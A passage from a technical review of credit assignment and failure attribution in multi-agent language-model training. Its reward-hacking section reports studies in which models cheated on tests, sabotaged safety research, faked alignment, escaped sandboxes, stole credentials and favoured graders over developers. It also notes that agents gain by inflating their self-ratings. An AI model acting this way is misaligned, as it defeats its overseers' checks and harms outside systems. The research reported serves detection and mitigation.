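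The gains over shared reward in the earlier table may not carry over to other training algorithms. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits how far the probability of a whole answer can change in one update, CCPO beat shared reward by 1.4 points on the same 500 problems with one model, but scored 2.6 points lower than shared reward with another model and 0.2 points lower with a team of two different models. Each figure comes from a single training run. The swings of 10 points or more on the smaller competition set are also less dramatic than they look, because the set has only 40 questions and 12.5 points is five of them.

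The same paper tests SEPO, a signal that needs less computation, in which the two agents rate themselves and each other. The team's result counts as +1 or −1, and an agent with a higher rating gets slightly more of the credit for a success or the blame for a failure. In the GSPO tests, SEPO matched or slightly beat shared reward on the 500 problems. But if the team succeeds with probability p, raising an agent's rating changes its expected reward in proportion to 2p − 1. So when the team is more likely to succeed than fail, an agent gains by rating itself highly, whether or not it helped.

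*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) extends removal to an orchestrator with several subagents. Its method, SHARP, hides one subagent's work, keeps everything else in place, and checks whether the final answer is still right. In one example, a subagent finds that a historical percentage was 92%. Without that report, the orchestrator guesses 85% from memory and gets the question wrong. The final answer scores 1 with the report and 0 without it, so the subagent's credit is 1 − 0 = 1.

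SHARP's name refers to the Shapley value, but its formula is the difference reward, so two subagents that find the same fact each get a credit of 0 instead of the ½ that the Shapley value would give. After training, hiding a subagent's work turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 13% of cases and a wrong answer into a right one in about 4%. The credit was zero in the other 83%.

SHARP adds this credit to the shared reward, with a weight of 0.9 on each, plus a small reward for valid tool calls. If R is the team's result and R₋ the result with the subagent's work hidden, the two main parts come to

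0.9 × R + 0.9 × (R − R₋) = 1.8 × (R − R₋/2)

This is the shared reward with half of R₋ as a baseline, so it is unbiased if R₋ does not depend on what the subagent wrote. That condition can fail when subagents work in sequence. Suppose one subagent finds the name of a building's architect, and the orchestrator then asks another where that architect was born. The second assignment still contains the name when the first report is hidden, so the answer is still right and the subagent that found the name gets no credit, as in the earlier door problem.

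The orchestrator gets a bonus proportional to the average of its subagents' credits, counting negative ones as zero. This can reward dependence on subagents even when it makes the orchestrator less accurate. Suppose one orchestrator answers from its own knowledge and is right 90% of the time, while another relies on a subagent and is right 60% of the time, always because of that subagent. With a bonus scale of 1, the first receives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second receives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.08.

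SHARP's headline results are average gains of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent ones. Both are relative improvements over the average score of a group of methods, some of which were untrained. Across four sets of research questions, SHARP averaged 32.56, compared with 26.33 for the two single-agent methods and 28.55 for the four multi-agent ones. The best of those six, a multi-agent method called MATPO that uses shared reward, scored 30.81, which is 1.75 points below SHARP.

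More than half of that lead comes from MuSiQue, the question set used for training, where SHARP scored 50.76 and MATPO 47.00 on 200 test questions. On FRAMES, another question set, the lead was only 0.19 points. The MuSiQue results also suggest that crediting only one role helps little. The score was 47.60 when only the orchestrator received credit and 48.00 when only the subagents did.

C3 credits individual messages. According to Zhang, the trainer keeps the conversation up to a message fixed, samples other messages the agent could have written there, and compares the outcomes. Unlike removal, this method compares the message with another plausible one instead of an unnatural silence, and it lets later agents respond to the change. *The Trace Is the State* replays conversations from saved points in a similar way.

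In a survey of credit assignment, Zhang warns that a saved conversation may not be enough to replay it faithfully. Feeding the same text back into a model does not restore the model's exact internal state, and even restoring that state would not undo later changes to a web page or database. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical continuations to see how much their results vary. A difference in results between two messages means little if it is no larger than that variation.

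### The price in extra runs

The table shows the extra work for eight attempts at one task, with ten subagent reports in each attempt. For C3, it assumes four alternatives to each report.

| Signal | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Shared reward, with or without normalization per agent | None |
| Frozen subagents | None |
| LEAD-RL | 80 reports for the judge to read |
| CCPO, removing one agent | 8 runs without that agent |
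| SHARP | 80 runs with one subagent's work hidden |
| C3 | 320 continuations |

Runs differ in length, so these counts are only a rough guide to the computation required. SHARP's hidden runs can proceed in parallel, but they still increased the time per training batch from about 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained team then used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. In the comparison, the shared-reward team received no extra training to make up for the difference in time.

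The number of messages C3 generates can grow with the square of the conversation's length, because each alternative message may require a new version of everything after it. For a conversation of ten messages with four alternatives to each, the trainer generates 4 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 220 messages. For 100 messages, it generates 20,200.

The evidence is weakest for large teams, where assigning credit would take the most computation. CCPO was tested on pairs of agents solving mathematics problems, and SHARP on search and document questions, both with models of at most 8 billion parameters. LEAD-RL improved two larger models on five sets of research questions, but it was compared with other ways of assigning credit on only one model and one benchmark, BrowseComp. None of these experiments used close to the 100 subagents that K2.5 can use. Earlier experiments with routed agents suggest that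 contribution signals should help more in larger teams, but those agents did not delegate work to one another.

A team of two or three agents can therefore start training with a shared reward, normalized separately for each agent. If helpful reports become rarer during training, as they did for Wu and colleagues, judging the reports is the next step that takes the least extra computation. Reruns make most sense when they are short or when the trainer applies them to a sample of attempts.

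### Was it worth starting a subagent?

All of these methods have trouble assigning credit to the orchestrator's decision to start a subagent. When the orchestrator delegates and the team succeeds, nobody knows whether the orchestrator would have succeeded alone, because there is no run without the subagent to score.

Comparing past attempts with and without subagents can give the wrong answer, because the orchestrator tends to delegate harder tasks. Suppose a subagent raises the chance of success by 10 points on every task:

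| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a subagent | 24 of 80 succeed (30%) | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) | 42% |
| Without a subagent | 4 of 20 succeed (20%) | 64 of 80 succeed (80%) | 68% |

Subagents help with both kinds of task, but the totals make them look harmful.

GRPO avoids part of this problem by comparing attempts at the same task. For a decision at the start, the shared reward gives an unbiased signal as long as the orchestrator sometimes makes each choice. But if it starts a subagent 95% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts will contain no attempt in which it works alone. Credit is harder to assign for later decisions, because by then the attempts have followed different paths and no longer face the same choice.

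Hiding a subagent's report, as SHARP does, measures what the team would have lost if the report had never arrived, not what it gained by starting the subagent. If the orchestrator had never delegated the work, it would have had the subagent's share of the time and tokens to spend, and might have done the search itself. A subagent can therefore get full credit for its report even if starting the subagent was a waste.

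The direct solution is to save the state just before the decision and run both branches. In a survey of credit assignment, Zhang proves that the average difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the decision's effect, provided that both branches start from the same restored state and continue under the same policy and scoring rules. But the method needs many runs. If each branch succeeds about half the time, measuring the effect with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 200 pairs of runs, and an attempt with 20 such decisions has 20 places to branch, each needing its own pairs.

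In practice, trainers have relied on indirect methods. K2.5's parallel reward makes the orchestrator try delegation often enough to learn from the results, and tasks too long for a single agent make the benefit of delegating large and easy to detect. Other systems estimate task complexity or search through possible plans. In a collection of 84 papers and systems up to May 2026, Zhang found none that explicitly estimated what would have happened without the subagent, and none that trained the orchestrator's decision to stop working and answer. Training that decision raises the same problem, because the extra work that might have changed the answer was never done.

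## Finding and correcting reinforcement of the wrong behaviour

Training strengthens whatever behaviour gets more credit than its alternatives, whether or not anyone wanted it. Suppose an agent shows some behaviour with probability p, and a single parameter, the log-odds, controls it. With learning rate η, the average update to the log-odds is

η × p(1 − p) × (average credit with the behaviour − average credit without it)

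Training can reinforce an unwanted behaviour for three reasons. The behaviour may get more credit than its alternatives through luck in the training episodes, even if their averages would be equal in the long run. A credit rule, judge or critic may be biased towards it. Or the behaviour may actually raise the score because the score measures the wrong thing. Reducing noise helps only against luck. Correcting a bias requires a different credit rule, and a faulty score has to be replaced.

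Some bad behaviours arise even when credit is assigned correctly. Agents become lazy and orchestrators stop delegating because of updates that were right at the time, and both need more exploration.

### Habits that drift by chance

Give each agent in the counting example a second choice that has no effect on the outcome, such as whether to end its messages with a greeting. Let h_i be 1 if agent i adds the greeting and 0 if it doesn't, each with probability 1/2. After each episode, the log-odds of greeting move by

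η × (h_i − ½)(G − N/2)

The average is zero, because G does not depend on the greeting. But G − N/2 has a standard deviation of √N/2, so a single step has a standard deviation of η√N/4. The steps go in random directions, and after T episodes the typical drift is

η × √(TN) / 4

With 100 agents, 10,000 episodes and a learning rate of 0.01, this comes to 2.5, which is enough to move the probability of a habit from 50% to 92%, or down to 8%. About a third of such habits would drift further.

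This is an upper estimate. The steps shrink as the policy grows more certain, and at 92% they are about half their original size. The teammates also improve. If they learn their good actions at the average rate, and the baseline keeps up with the rising mean, G varies less and less between episodes. The typical drift is then about 1.1, which raises the probability of a habit from 50% to roughly 75%.

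Using a quarter of the learning rate and four times as many episodes halves the drift while keeping the same average progress. Making the credit less noisy reduces the drift more. If each agent's credit includes only its own good action, with a baseline of ½, the upper estimate falls from 2.5 to 0.25, or from 92% to 56% as a probability. If the credit were the difference between the outcome with and without the greeting, it would be exactly zero every time, and the habit would not drift.

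Drift toward one action can also reinforce itself. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, simulated a policy with three actions, two of which earn the same high reward. Each action's average update is proportional to its probability times its advantage, so the more common of the two good actions gains probability faster and eventually dominates. When both started equally likely, random sampling determined which one dominated, and separate runs produced very different policies. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced the variation between runs.

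Geodesic applied the same toy model to motives. Suppose an AI can complete its training tasks either to help the user or for some other reason, and both motives succeed equally often. The reward cannot distinguish between them, so the more common one becomes dominant. The simulated runs looked identical on the training tasks but behaved differently elsewhere. Geodesic cautions that the toy model does not prove that large language models behave this way.

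Psychologists have argued about accidental reinforcement for decades. In 1948 B. F. Skinner described an experiment in which eight hungry pigeons received food at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six developed distinct rituals, such as turning in circles or swinging the head. Skinner called this a kind of superstition and attributed it to the food happening to arrive just after whatever the bird was doing.

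In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag challenged this reading after recording pigeons' behaviour second by second. Nearly all their birds ended up pecking as the next feeding approached, and did other things earlier in the interval. Accidental reinforcement should give different birds different habits, so the shared pattern suggested a common cause, probably a natural tendency to peck when food is due. Likewise, a habit that trained agents develop in every training run probably has a cause other than luck.

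### When the credit rule favours the wrong action

*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors that arise when every step of an attempt gets the final reward. Training reinforces redundant steps in successful attempts and penalises useful steps in failed ones.

In plain GRPO these errors are mostly noise. If a redundant step is equally common in successes and failures, its rewards and penalties cancel on average. A useful step is more common in successes, so its average credit is positive even though it is penalized in some attempts. The errors become a bias when something skews the comparison, as winner-take-all rewards do and judges can.

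Comparing actions from the same state, as GiGPO does, can also be biased if the recorded state leaves out part of the history. *BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) shows two cases where such a comparison gave a useful step negative credit. In ALFWorld, the set of household tasks, the step was picking up the remote control the task required. In WebShop, the simulated store, it was choosing the blanket size the customer had asked for, in an attempt that later failed for other reasons.

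Their method, BLPO, corrects such credit with experience from other tasks:

1. Hand-written rules sort each moment by how far the task has progressed, and each action by its function. Picking up a remote control then belongs with picking up a CD or a roll of toilet paper, if those were the objects to fetch.
2. For each action, the trainer takes the reward that followed and subtracts the average for that exact situation, so that easy tasks don't make their actions look good.
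3. A running memory averages these differences across tasks and updates, and older results gradually fade.
4. The trainer compares the functions available at the same stage of progress. It shrinks the resulting credit if only a few situations support it.

In both cases, the pooled evidence turned the combined credit for the step positive, and the pooled part stayed positive when Chen and colleagues left out everything from that task. However, these two chosen examples don't show how often such errors occur. With only eight attempts per task, luck could also have produced the negative credit.

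The ablations are stronger evidence that biased credit does harm. The table shows success rates in percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Version | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BLPO | 94.0 | 91.5 | 74.0 |
| No pooled credit | 92.3 | 83.5 | 68.5 |
| Memory restricted to the same task | 87.6 | 82.0 | 67.0 |

Training with poorly supported step credit gave worse results than training with no step credit. Without the correction for difficulty in step 2, success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks fell to 82.0%, which was also lower than without pooled credit.

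Huo and colleagues instead base credit on the environment's text responses. In ALFWorld, "Nothing happens" scores −1, and a response such as "You open" or "You pick up" followed by an object scores +1. A run of recent steps without a positive response adds a further penalty. The trainer turns the total into a weight and multiplies the step's return by it.

This can weaken redundant steps in successful attempts. But if a failed attempt earns 0, weighting it still gives 0, so the method does not directly address the other error that Huo and colleagues describe, which affects useful steps in failed attempts.

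With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method succeeded on 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.9% for GiGPO and 92.7% for GraphGPO. On WebShop it reached 75.9%, above GiGPO's 73.8% but below GraphGPO's 78.7%. These comparisons call for caution because both papers take most of their baseline results from earlier work. For GRPO with this model, Chen and colleagues report a WebShop score of 56.8%, while Huo and colleagues report 71.4%. That difference is larger than either paper's reported gains over the best earlier methods.

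### When the score rewards the wrong thing

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. The credit for such a hack is accurate because the hack does raise the score. An example from teams is spurious parallelism, in which an orchestrator starts needless subagents to collect a bonus.

More accurate credit makes this problem worse. Suppose one of 101 agents in the counting example finds a way to add a point to the count without doing any work. The benefit takes about 400 episodes to stand out from the noise under shared reward, but only four with a difference reward. Better credit assignment speeds up learning the hack as much as learning honest work. Teammates can also learn to help, because a contribution signal will reward an agent that raises the score by giving the hacker access to the test files.

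Hacking can also appear late in training, so its absence early on doesn't rule it out. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest work earned 0.8 on average, because the model could solve only 80% of the tasks, while a hack always earned 1. If the hack started out rare, the policy learned honest work first, then switched to the hack as training continued. With small batches, the policy happened to try the hack early in some runs and learned it without learning honest work first.

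#### Hacking that spreads beyond the task

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that allowed cheating. The models that learned to cheat also became misaligned more broadly. They reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research, and pretended to share their developers' aims.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They made the test cases for 103 coding problems incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at two ways to cheat, and after 24 GRPO updates the models cheated almost every time. They then scored each model on ten measures of misalignment, including one scenario in which the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system and another in which it could frame a colleague.

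Misalignment rose along with cheating. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise, and closing the loopholes in the environment kept misalignment low. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case, also kept it low. Models trained with that prompt still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting may not work everywhere, since Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit.

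Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. Its answers about cheating were then favourable, even under hostile questioning. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. A model's answers about a behaviour are therefore a poor guide to the effects of reinforcing it.

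In a larger test at Anthropic, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an Opus-class model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint that training started from never made unauthorized attacks.

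The trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no way to earn reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation and, unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues, no sabotage of research. They warn that ordinary alignment tests would reveal little of this model's misalignment. A trainer should therefore include tests in which the model can see a grader and has a way to cheat it.

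#### Siding with the grader

A model can also learn to do whatever it believes the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured this tendency by changing the belief and watching the behaviour. They trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style and the developer prefers the alternative. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is

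rate of the style when the grader wants it − rate of the style when the developer wants it

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Giving the two parties opposite preferences rules out the simpler explanation that the documents merely made one style more familiar.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. The grader gap grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed near zero. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish the task without it. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more so than for the early checkpoint.

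To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known habits. On one coding style, the gap was 33 points for an ordinary open model and 86 for a copy that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. A second model, a weaker reward hacker, showed a much smaller change. The test seems to measure a real tendency. However, the result for o3 comes from a single training run, so it cannot show which feature of training caused the growth.

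#### Why general traits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several laboratories, gives a general account of such changes using a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which separates and measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked the framework on several models and training methods. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

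If 10,000 attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one environment gets updates from 100 attempts, while a habit that helps in all of them gets updates from all 10,000, so training reinforces the habit more. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reward-seeking carries over between environments better than local skills do. When reward-seeking was rarer at the start, it needed more environments to become dominant, but it still became dominant with enough variety. The model assumes that reward-seeking helps, so it describes when such a trait would spread, not whether real training meets those conditions.

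All this work concerns what training rewards, not how the reward is divided. The experiments on hacking and on grader preferences trained single models and did not compare credit rules, so they do not show that shared reward caused the behaviour or that finer credit would have prevented it. The work still matters for credit assignment because a rewarded hack can change a model's behaviour far outside the task where it learned the hack. The score therefore needs checking before anyone makes the credit more precise.

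### Tracing a habit to its cause

A trainer who notices a suspicious habit can first measure how far habits drift by luck, by tracking behaviours that could not plausibly affect the outcome, such as greetings or the choice between two equivalent commands. Suppose the log-odds of 20 such behaviours change during training with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the suspicious habit grows from 10% to 40%, its log-odds rise by 1.8, or three standard deviations, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The comparison behaviours should start at about the same frequency as the suspicious one, because rare behaviours drift less.

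A second test is to repeat training several times from the same starting weights with different random sampling. If only luck is at work, a habit is as likely to grow as to shrink, so six independent runs will all move the same way only about 3% of the time, while two runs will do so half the time. Agreement across six runs therefore makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it does not prove that the habit earns more credit than its alternatives, because in Geodesic's model the more common of two equally good actions tends to become even more common. Starting a few runs with the habit made rarer would show whether it grows because it earns more credit or because it was more common at the start.

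To find out what a suspicious action does, the trainer can restore a saved state, replace the action with an ordinary one, and let the team continue. Comparing past attempts with and without the action is not enough, since agents may use it mainly on hard tasks. The trainer should score the reruns with both the training score and a stricter measure not used in training.

| Effect of the action on the training score | Effect on the stricter measure | Likely explanation |
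|---|---|---|
| None | None | Luck if runs disagree, possibly biased credit if they agree |
| Raises it | None, or lowers it | Faulty score |
| Raises it | Raises it | Useful behaviour |
| None, or lowers it | Raises it | Useful behaviour that the score misses |

If a teammate did the same thing, the trainer should remove both copies at once to see whether either was needed.

To check for biased credit, the trainer can freeze the policy, collect a large set of attempts, and compute the average update to the habit under both the current credit rule and shared reward with a proper baseline. Shared reward is unbiased, so if the two averages clearly have opposite signs, the credit rule is at fault. This test needs no reruns, but it cannot detect a faulty score, because that would affect both averages.

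A stricter measure can run alongside the reward throughout training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* scored every solution with two programs, an insecure checker that set the reward and a secure one that did not. The difference between their scores indicated how much the model was hacking. This gap rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and no run produced a high rate of hacking. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the insecure checker's limited tests had missed. A growing gap therefore doesn't prove hacking, but it is a reason to read some of the solutions that caused it.

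### Penalties and step-level rewards

The best way to fix a faulty score is to close the loophole. When this isn't possible, a trainer can penalize the forbidden step directly, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

The average penalty for cheating has to exceed what the agent gains from it. If success is worth 1 and cheating raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%, the agent gains 0.3 on average by cheating. The penalty must then be above 0.3 if a check catches every case, or above 0.6 if it catches half. The agent may also learn to cheat in ways that the check misses. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalties may change a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards without changing its underlying preferences.

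GRPO can magnify or shrink a penalty depending on the other attempts in the group. Chen and colleagues give 10 for success, 0 for failure, and −0.1 for any reply in the wrong format, whatever the outcome. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail and one contains a badly formatted reply. That attempt's advantage is −2.65, because dividing by the group's small standard deviation magnifies the penalty. If four attempts succeed and four fail, the same mistake lowers the attempt's advantage by only 0.02. In both cases, the penalty also lowers the advantage of every correct step in the attempt. Adding the penalty after standardization, and only to the tokens of the offending step, keeps its size constant and avoids penalizing the other steps. In a team, the penalty should apply only to the agent that took that step.

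Rewards for good steps are riskier, because an agent can collect them without making progress. Under Huo and colleagues' rules, opening an irrelevant drawer counts as a positive step. In a successful attempt it would receive extra weight, so an agent might learn to open drawers it doesn't need. BLPO is harder to game this way because its hand-written rules decide only which actions to compare, and the credit comes from the rewards that followed. Opening drawers would gain credit only if it tended to come before success.

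Capping the total step reward per attempt can keep an agent from collecting step rewards instead of doing the task. If success earns 1 and step rewards total at most b, an agent that succeeds with probability s earns at least s on average, while one that only collects step rewards earns at most b. Doing the task therefore earns more whenever b is smaller than s. But on a task that the agent solves 5% of the time, the step rewards would have to total less than 0.05. Step rewards are therefore easiest to game on hard tasks, where agents need them most. Larger step rewards on these tasks should depend on something the agent cannot repeat or fake, such as a check of the environment's state, and should shrink as successes become more common.

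## Attributing results in evaluations and live systems

An evaluator may need to identify which agent caused a failure, or which decision raised a company's sales, without retraining anything. Training can use signals that are right only on average over thousands of episodes, but an evaluator often has to explain a single result. The natural starting point is the log of what the agents wrote and did.

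### Reading the log

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues tested whether language models can find the cause of a failure. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of agent teams failing at tasks that required web browsing and other tools. A hand-built team produced 58 of the logs, and automatically assembled teams produced the other 126. Experts read each log and marked the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the attempt succeed. The best method named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time.

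Newer methods do better, and one of the best is EMFA, from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). It works backwards from the wrong answer to find the information that led to it, then separates the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an approach that isn't working. Finally, a language model judges which of up to four candidate corrections would have made the attempt succeed. The table shows accuracy in percent.

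| Method | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log in one prompt | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| CHIEF, an earlier 2026 method | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

EMFA's lead over CHIEF in finding the step on the hand-built team's logs comes to two logs out of 58.

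Some failures are hard to explain because the log is incomplete. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When could not be reliably explained from these logs. It collected 220 new failures with full inputs and system settings. The same method found the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases with this information and in 17% without it. Letting a model rerun parts of the attempt raised accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, so recording the inputs is the better place to start.

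Experts also disagree about which step failed. When three of them independently marked 289 logs for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), they differed in up to about 60% of cases. One analyst may expect a team to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The paper argues that benchmarks with one correct label per failure therefore make language models look worse at finding the failing step than they are.

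The result also depends on the rule for assigning blame. If a researcher agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it, the decisive error under Who&When's definition is the researcher's, because correcting it would have saved the attempt. Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because the team could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. Such cases are common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. It also traced 44 failures labelled "incorrect verification" to five kinds of origin, including wrong decisions, fabrications and garbled handoffs, so a developer could not tell from the label alone what to fix.

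High accuracy can also be an artefact of the labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always blames the last step, regardless of what happened, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the failures they examined. Many agents fail by giving up early, and by convention the label then goes to the point where the agent gave up, usually the end. When the researchers replayed 596 failures of customer-service agents, they found that only 66 contained a step that made the goal unreachable. On failures of that kind, the last-step rule did little better than chance. An evaluator should therefore report how far a method beats the best rule based only on a step's position.

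*Who&When Pro* avoids disputed labels by planting the errors. Its pipeline replays a successful attempt exactly up to a chosen point, then injects a mistake. According to *ReCast* (2026), the pipeline keeps only the attempts that fail because of the mistake. The process produced 12,326 failures with known causes, although planted mistakes may not resemble those that agents make on their own.

### Comparing the labels with reruns

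Rerunning an attempt from several points shows where its chance of success fell. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define V_t as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the situation after step t. The loss at step t is

Δ_t = V_{t−1} − V_t

On a failed attempt, these losses in the chance of success add up to the agent's success rate at the start. Suppose an agent normally succeeds 60% of the time, and its chance of success is 55% before step 11 and 10% after it. Step 11 accounts for 0.45 of the 0.60 lost, or three quarters. RUDDER computes similar differences from a network's predictions instead of measured success rates.

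Shen and colleagues measured V, the chance of success, throughout 47 failed attempts by a coding agent to fix real software bugs, using an average of 331 continuations per attempt. They then asked four leading language models to mark the first mistake in each log. The measured chance of success did not fall at 66% of the marked steps. The models picked the step with the largest drop in only 7 of 188 answers. Restarting the agent at a point chosen from the measurements raised its expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting it at a step marked by a model gave no improvement.

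This result has two limitations. Shen and colleagues ran at least 16 continuations on each side of a marked step, which gives the difference a standard error of up to 0.18, so they could easily have missed a small loss at any one step. More importantly, V compares an action with what the agent usually does, whereas the label is about correcting the action. If an agent misreads a certain table in nearly every attempt, its chance of success is low from the start and hardly falls when it misreads the table, but correcting that step might still rescue the attempt. Such constant errors were probably rare in this experiment, since the agent had solved each task in two to six of eight tries.

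### Two worlds with the same log

Even a long log that every reader agrees about can be insufficient to attribute results. Zhang's proof of this, mentioned earlier in connection with GiGPO, relies on a hidden coin toss. In a server example, the coin toss could be a warning light that is on half the time and isn't recorded in the log. The agent restarts the server whenever the light is on and otherwise leaves it alone, and every attempt succeeds. The table shows two worlds that fit these facts.

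| Warning light | World A, restart | World A, no restart | World B, restart | World B, no restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Off | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

The agent always restarts when the light is on and never when it is off, so the logs cover only those two cases, and their outcomes are the same in both worlds. In world A, restarting rescues the attempt when the light is on and does no harm when it is off, so the average effect of restarting is +1/2. In world B, restarting is unnecessary when the light is on and would cause a failure when it is off, so the average effect is −1/2. Neither more logs from this agent nor better analysis of them would distinguish the two worlds.

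Recording the light would not be enough either, because the agent never leaves the server alone when the light is on. To estimate an effect from logs, an evaluator needs a record of everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, and examples of each choice in the same circumstances.

### Restoring the state and changing one action

The evaluator can solve this in the same way as for the decision to start a subagent, by restoring the exact state and running both branches. In the server example, the evaluator would return to a moment when the light was on and leave the server alone.

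The original action has to be rerun too, because an agent may succeed on a second try without any correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built this comparison into a benchmark set in the simulated back office of an online shop. A language model reads a failed attempt, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The score is

success rate after the replacement − success rate after repeating the original action

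with five continuations for each. When the original action was repeated at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, although nothing had been corrected. Subtracting a second set of such repeats brought this baseline to −0.6 points. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points over 62 failures.

In one of these failures, a worker had issued refunds for late deliveries and then sent the customer an incomplete email. One model replaced the email, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the original, so it scored +80 points. Another model instead changed the amount of the last refund, one step earlier. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five for the original refund, so it scored −60. Five continuations per branch are too few to settle a single case, because the difference has a standard error of 32 points if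 both branches succeed half the time. The benchmark averages over many failures to gain precision, but even then, none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

An evaluator can reduce this noise by giving both branches the same random events, such as the same tool failures. If outcomes have a standard deviation of σ and the correlation between the two branches is ρ, the average difference over n pairs has a standard error of

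√(2σ²(1 − ρ) / n)

With σ = 1 and 50 pairs, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.20 for independent branches and 0.09 if the correlation is 0.8. The benefit of pairing shrinks if the branches soon diverge and face different events.

#### Text is not the whole state

Feeding the conversation back to the model does not undo changes to the environment. If the agent deleted a file at step 8, the file is still missing when the evaluator edits step 8 out of the transcript. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that such an edit measures the effect of what the agent sees in the current environment. To measure the full effect of deleting the file, the evaluator has to restore the environment from before step 8 and let the attempt continue from there.

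Even a saved environment may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved files omitted the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. Comparing the five copies of each state with one another would not have revealed the problem, because they always agreed. Comparing final grades would also have missed it, because the grades matched even before the fix.

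The right way to check a replay depends on the question it is meant to answer. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed attempts from AppWorld, the set of simulated apps. Only 42 replays reproduced the original printed text, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. But most of the mismatches were in the printed expiry times of login tokens. When only the database changes and test results had to match, 66 replays matched without the reset and 70 with it.

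Reconstructions that match at one moment can still diverge later. In one case, two reconstructions matched on all three checks, but the same password-reset request then stored a different code in each because their random number generators were at different positions. An evaluator needs an exact replay to determine whether a particular attempt would have succeeded. To estimate an average effect, the evaluator only needs restored attempts that behave like the original on average, and their random events can differ.

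### Testing ten actions at once

Suppose ten actions might affect a score, the evaluator can afford 400 runs, and the score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 1. The obvious plan is to test the actions one at a time, with 40 runs each. Comparing 20 runs that include an action with 20 that don't gives a standard error of

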